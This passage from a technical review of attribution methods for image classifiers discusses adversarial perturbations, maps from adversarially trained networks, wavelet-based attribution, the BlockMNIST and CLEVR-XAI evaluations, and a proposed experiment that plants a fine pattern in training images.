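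Yin and colleagues computed such perturbations for whole test sets with PGD, which takes repeated small steps that increase the classification loss. For an ordinary network, the perturbations had roughly equal strength at all frequencies, so they contained far more fine detail than photographs do. This confirms that the grain in a raw gradient reflects real sensitivity. The random changes used to test FORGrad could hardly detect this sensitivity.

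The ordinary network was easy to disturb at most of the lower frequencies as well as at high ones, so an attacker limited to coarse patterns should still be able to fool it. Yin and colleagues give this as the reason JPEG compression, which removes fine detail, fails as a defence.

Like the added waves, adversarial patterns do not show what contributed to the original decision, but they may still be meaningful. Yin and colleagues cite experiments by Ilyas and colleagues (2019) in which imperceptibly altered images contained features useful for classifying new images. They suspect these features are related to the nearly invisible detail in their own high-pass test.

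### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training makes a network robust by training it on perturbed images. It minimises the average of the worst loss within a small distance $\epsilon$ of each image:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}L(x+\delta)\;\approx\;L(x)+\epsilon\,\lVert\nabla L(x)\rVert$$

The approximation holds for small $\epsilon$ and Euclidean distance, and it shows that this training penalises large gradients. In the two-wave example, the training would push the classifier to stop using the fast wave, which needs a weight of 10, and keep the slow one, which needs only 0.1.

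In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 on 1,735 ImageNet images that all four networks classified correctly. The raw gradients of the ordinary networks were grainy, while those of the adversarially trained networks showed clear structure, such as the outline of a goblet. They then measured the rank correlation between each image's gradient maps before and after adding random noise to the image. The average correlation was about 36 times higher for the adversarially trained networks. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the ordinary networks' average must have been below about 0.03, so the noise almost completely changed how their gradients ranked the pixels.

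The attribution method was the same for both kinds of network, so taking a derivative does not by itself make a map grainy. Downsampling does not fully explain the grain either, because both versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, including max-pooling and stride, yet only one has a grainy gradient. Muzellec and colleagues also found grain in untrained networks, so downsampling layers may produce it by default, but training can evidently suppress it.

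The comparison cannot show whether the grain in the ordinary network was useful. Accuracy fell from 75.6% for the ordinary ResNet-50 to 56.3% for the robust one, and from 68.9% to 50.9% for GoogLeNet. The robust networks may have lost some of that accuracy by learning to ignore fine detail. This is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because the network that Yin and colleagues restricted to coarse waves lost only about 5 points. As in the experiment with smoothed ReLUs, the smooth map describes a different classifier. The comparison also provides little evidence about perturbation methods, because their masks would smooth the maps of either network.

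Bansal and colleagues also warn that smoothing a map can make it resemble an explanation of another network. As they increased the number of SmoothGrad samples to 800, the ordinary ResNet-50's map became up to 1.4 times more similar to the robust version's raw gradient. Guided backpropagation raised the average similarity from 0.239 to 0.377. Both comparisons use SSIM, which gives low scores to noisy maps, so removing noise could raise the similarity even if each map correctly described its own network. Some overlap is also expected because both networks recognised the same object. The warning is still reasonable for anyone comparing networks using smoothed maps.

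### Attribution by scale

Wavelet methods test directly which image frequencies mattered to the classifier, and where. A wavelet is a small pattern with a particular position and size, whose values average to zero. The simplest wavelet transform turns two neighbouring pixels $a$ and $b$ into $(a+b)/\sqrt2$, which goes on to the coarser scales, and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$, which holds the fine detail. Repeating this gives coefficients, each with a location and scale, that together rebuild the image exactly.

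The Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM), from Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, takes the gradient with respect to these coefficients instead of the pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient for coefficient $z_k$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_k}=\sum_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\psi_k(i)$$

where $\psi_k(i)$ is the value at pixel $i$ of the pattern that belongs to $z_k$. This rearranges the raw gradient without adding information. If the gradients at two neighbouring pixels are 1 and −1, the coarse coefficient gets 0 and the fine one gets $\sqrt2$, so any grain in the raw gradient becomes importance at fine scales.

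One version of WAM applies Integrated Gradients to the coefficients, so it also accounts for how much of each pattern the image contains. Averaged over 1,000 ImageNet explanations, this version assigned more importance to fine scales in an ordinary ResNet than in three adversarially trained ones. The result agrees with the frequency-band tests, but any distortion in the gradient could affect it.

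An earlier method, the Wavelet Scale Attribution Method (WCAM), avoids this problem because it uses only the classifier's outputs. Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues laid a grid of 28 by 28 cells over the wavelet transform, weakened the cells by quasi-random amounts, rebuilt the image and ran the classifier. The importance of cell $k$ is its total Sobol index:

$$S_{T_k}=\frac{\mathbb E\big[(f(A)-f(C^{(k)}))^2\big]}{2\operatorname{Var}(f)}$$

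Here $A$ and $C^{(k)}$ are images made with two masks that differ only in cell $k$. The index is the share of the output's variation that involves cell $k$, including its interactions with other cells.

Again, ordinary networks gave more weight to fine scales than adversarially trained networks did. Because WCAM takes no derivatives, the difference must come from how the networks respond to substantial changes in the image. This is better evidence than a grainy gradient that ordinary networks use fine detail.

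In one photograph of a fox, WCAM showed that the ear mattered at several scales, including details of one to two pixels such as fur. For the hind leg, only the overall shape mattered, at four to eight pixels. However, on a 224-pixel image, a WCAM cell at the finest scale covers about 16 by 16 pixels, so the method can show that fine detail mattered in an area but not which individual pixels mattered.

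The scale information also made WCAM's scores better at predicting changes in the output. On ResNet50, WCAM had a μFidelity of .191, but this fell to −.037 when Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues summed the scores over all scales to get an ordinary attribution map. The test used only 100 images. Coarse coefficients hold most of an image's energy, so a map that just ranked coarse scales first might also score well.

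### A planted digit

An experimenter who builds the dataset knows in advance where the evidence is. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, created BlockMNIST, in which each image consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block contains the same square pattern of lines for both classes. The order of the blocks is random.

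The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the null block left almost every prediction unchanged. A good map should therefore highlight the digit. The raw gradients of an ordinary ResNet18 and a simple fully connected network highlighted both blocks, while the gradients of adversarially trained versions highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues explain this failure as feature leakage. The digit can appear in either half, so the network has to be sensitive to both. When they tested a version with the digit always on top, the ordinary networks' gradients no longer highlighted the null block. They also proved that leakage occurs in a simplified case where each image consists of ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, depending on the class, and the rest are 0. For a very wide network with one hidden layer, the gradient can be equally large at all five possible positions,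 even though only one holds the signal.

The gradient in the null block correctly shows that drawing part of a digit there would change the score, but it does not show what the network used. In the simplified case, gradient × input gives the right answer because the four unused positions contain 0. BlockMNIST is harder because the null block contains lines, and multiplying by the image would not remove the gradient on them.

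For real images, Shah and colleagues kept either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked pixels, retrained a network on each set and compared the accuracies. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the lowest-ranked pixels gave higher accuracy than the highest-ranked ones whenever each set contained less than 40% of the image. For robust networks, the highest-ranked pixels gave the higher accuracy, as intended. Retraining has the problems described for ROAR, so the BlockMNIST result is stronger evidence.

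Like the unfiltered background features that Kim and colleagues propose, feature leakage can explain attribution in the wrong area but not grain.

### Known objects in CLEVR-XAI

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) compared attribution methods on a network that answers questions about computer-generated scenes. Each scene has 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain grey surface. A question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" is about a single object, and the software that drew the scene provides that object's exact outline. The network correctly answered 98.2% of the 39,761 single-object questions.

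They used two measures. Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total score that falls on the target object:

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{object}}R_i}{\sum_i R_i}$$

Rank accuracy is the share of the K top-ranked pixels that lie on the object, where K is the number of pixels in the object. The table shows averages over correctly answered questions. Large objects are those with more than 1,000 pixels.

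| Method | Mass accuracy, all objects | Mass accuracy, large objects | Rank accuracy, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | .85 | .91 | .72 |
| Integrated Gradients | .71 | .80 | .53 |
| SmoothGrad | .60 | .80 | .49 |
| Guided backpropagation | .58 | .76 | .53 |
| Raw gradient | .49 | .82 | .34 |
| Gradient × input | .43 | .77 | .31 |
| Grad-CAM | .09 | .29 | .17 |

LRP scored highest on both measures, and the raw gradient did much worse. For large objects, the gap between them in mass accuracy shrank from .36 to .09, and the raw gradient beat Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Its low overall score therefore came mainly from questions about small or partly hidden objects. Grad-CAM's maps were smooth but the least accurate.

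The settings strongly affected the scores. Arras and colleagues chose the best version of each method on the same questions that they used for the final scores. The best version of LRP used the z⁺-rule in all hidden layers and a special rule for the input, while LRP with the ε-rule throughout the network did very poorly. Integrated Gradients dropped from .71 to .27 when the baseline was black instead of an average colour. SmoothGrad would have been little better than the raw gradient with the noise levels and sample sizes that Smilkov and colleagues recommend. The table therefore shows what each method can achieve when it is tuned well against known answers, and a user without such answers cannot repeat this tuning.

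The success of the z⁺-rule seems to contradict the finding by Sixt and colleagues that this rule loses information about the class. Arras and colleagues, whose network has 12 layers, suggest that the loss may matter only in very deep networks. The task may also explain the discrepancy. The network combines the question with image features after only four convolutional layers, so relevance can concentrate on the right object before it passes back through those layers. The map can then highlight the correct sphere without showing which details indicated "metal" and which indicated "rubber".

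CLEVR-XAI cannot settle the dispute about grain either, because a map that fills the sphere evenly and a map that marks a few scattered pixels on it both get a perfect mass accuracy. The comparison also leaves out Occlusion and RISE.

### A planted fine pattern

A more decisive experiment would combine a known location with a cue that exists only in fine detail. It could work as follows:

1. Add a small patch to each training photograph. Its pixels are slightly lighter or darker than mid-grey in a fixed, fine pattern. The second class gets the same pattern with light and dark swapped, so both patches have the same average brightness.
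2. Add a second patch with equally strong fine detail that has no connection to the class, and choose the photographs so that they do not reveal the class either.
3. Train a classifier and check what it uses. Swapping light and dark in the first patch should reverse the prediction, and blurring that patch should reduce accuracy to chance. Changing the second patch or the rest of the photograph should have no effect.
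4. Compute maps with every method. Measure how much of each map falls on the first patch, and whether its pixel-level structure matches the planted pattern.

We can use a linear classifier to work out what to expect inside the patch. Suppose it gives a weight of 1 to the light pixels, which have the value 0.6, and a weight of −1 to the dark pixels, which have the value 0.4.

| Method | Light pixel | Dark pixel |
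|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient × input | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Squared gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient after a strong low-pass filter | 0 | 0 |
| One-pixel Occlusion, black fill | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| One-pixel Occlusion, mid-grey fill | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Occlusion of the whole patch, per pixel | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Compared with a plain grey image, every pixel adds 0.1 to the score, so the correct map of contributions is completely smooth even though the cue is as fine as the image allows. The raw gradient instead shows the pattern the classifier responds to. Filtering the gradient would be an error here because it would remove the only evidence the classifier uses.

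In a trained deep network, the important measurement is how strong the raw gradient's grain is outside the first patch. Step 3 would already have shown that nothing there affects the prediction, so strong grain there would mean that the raw gradient greatly exaggerates the importance of fine detail. If the grain appeared almost only in the first patch and matched the planted pattern, the raw gradient would be a good guide to the detail the network uses.

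The first version of the experiment should keep the patches in fixed positions, because random positions could cause the same leakage as in BlockMNIST. A second version could replace the fine pattern with a small difference in brightness across the whole patch. If the maps were just as grainy with this coarse cue, reliance on fine detail could not be the cause of the grain.
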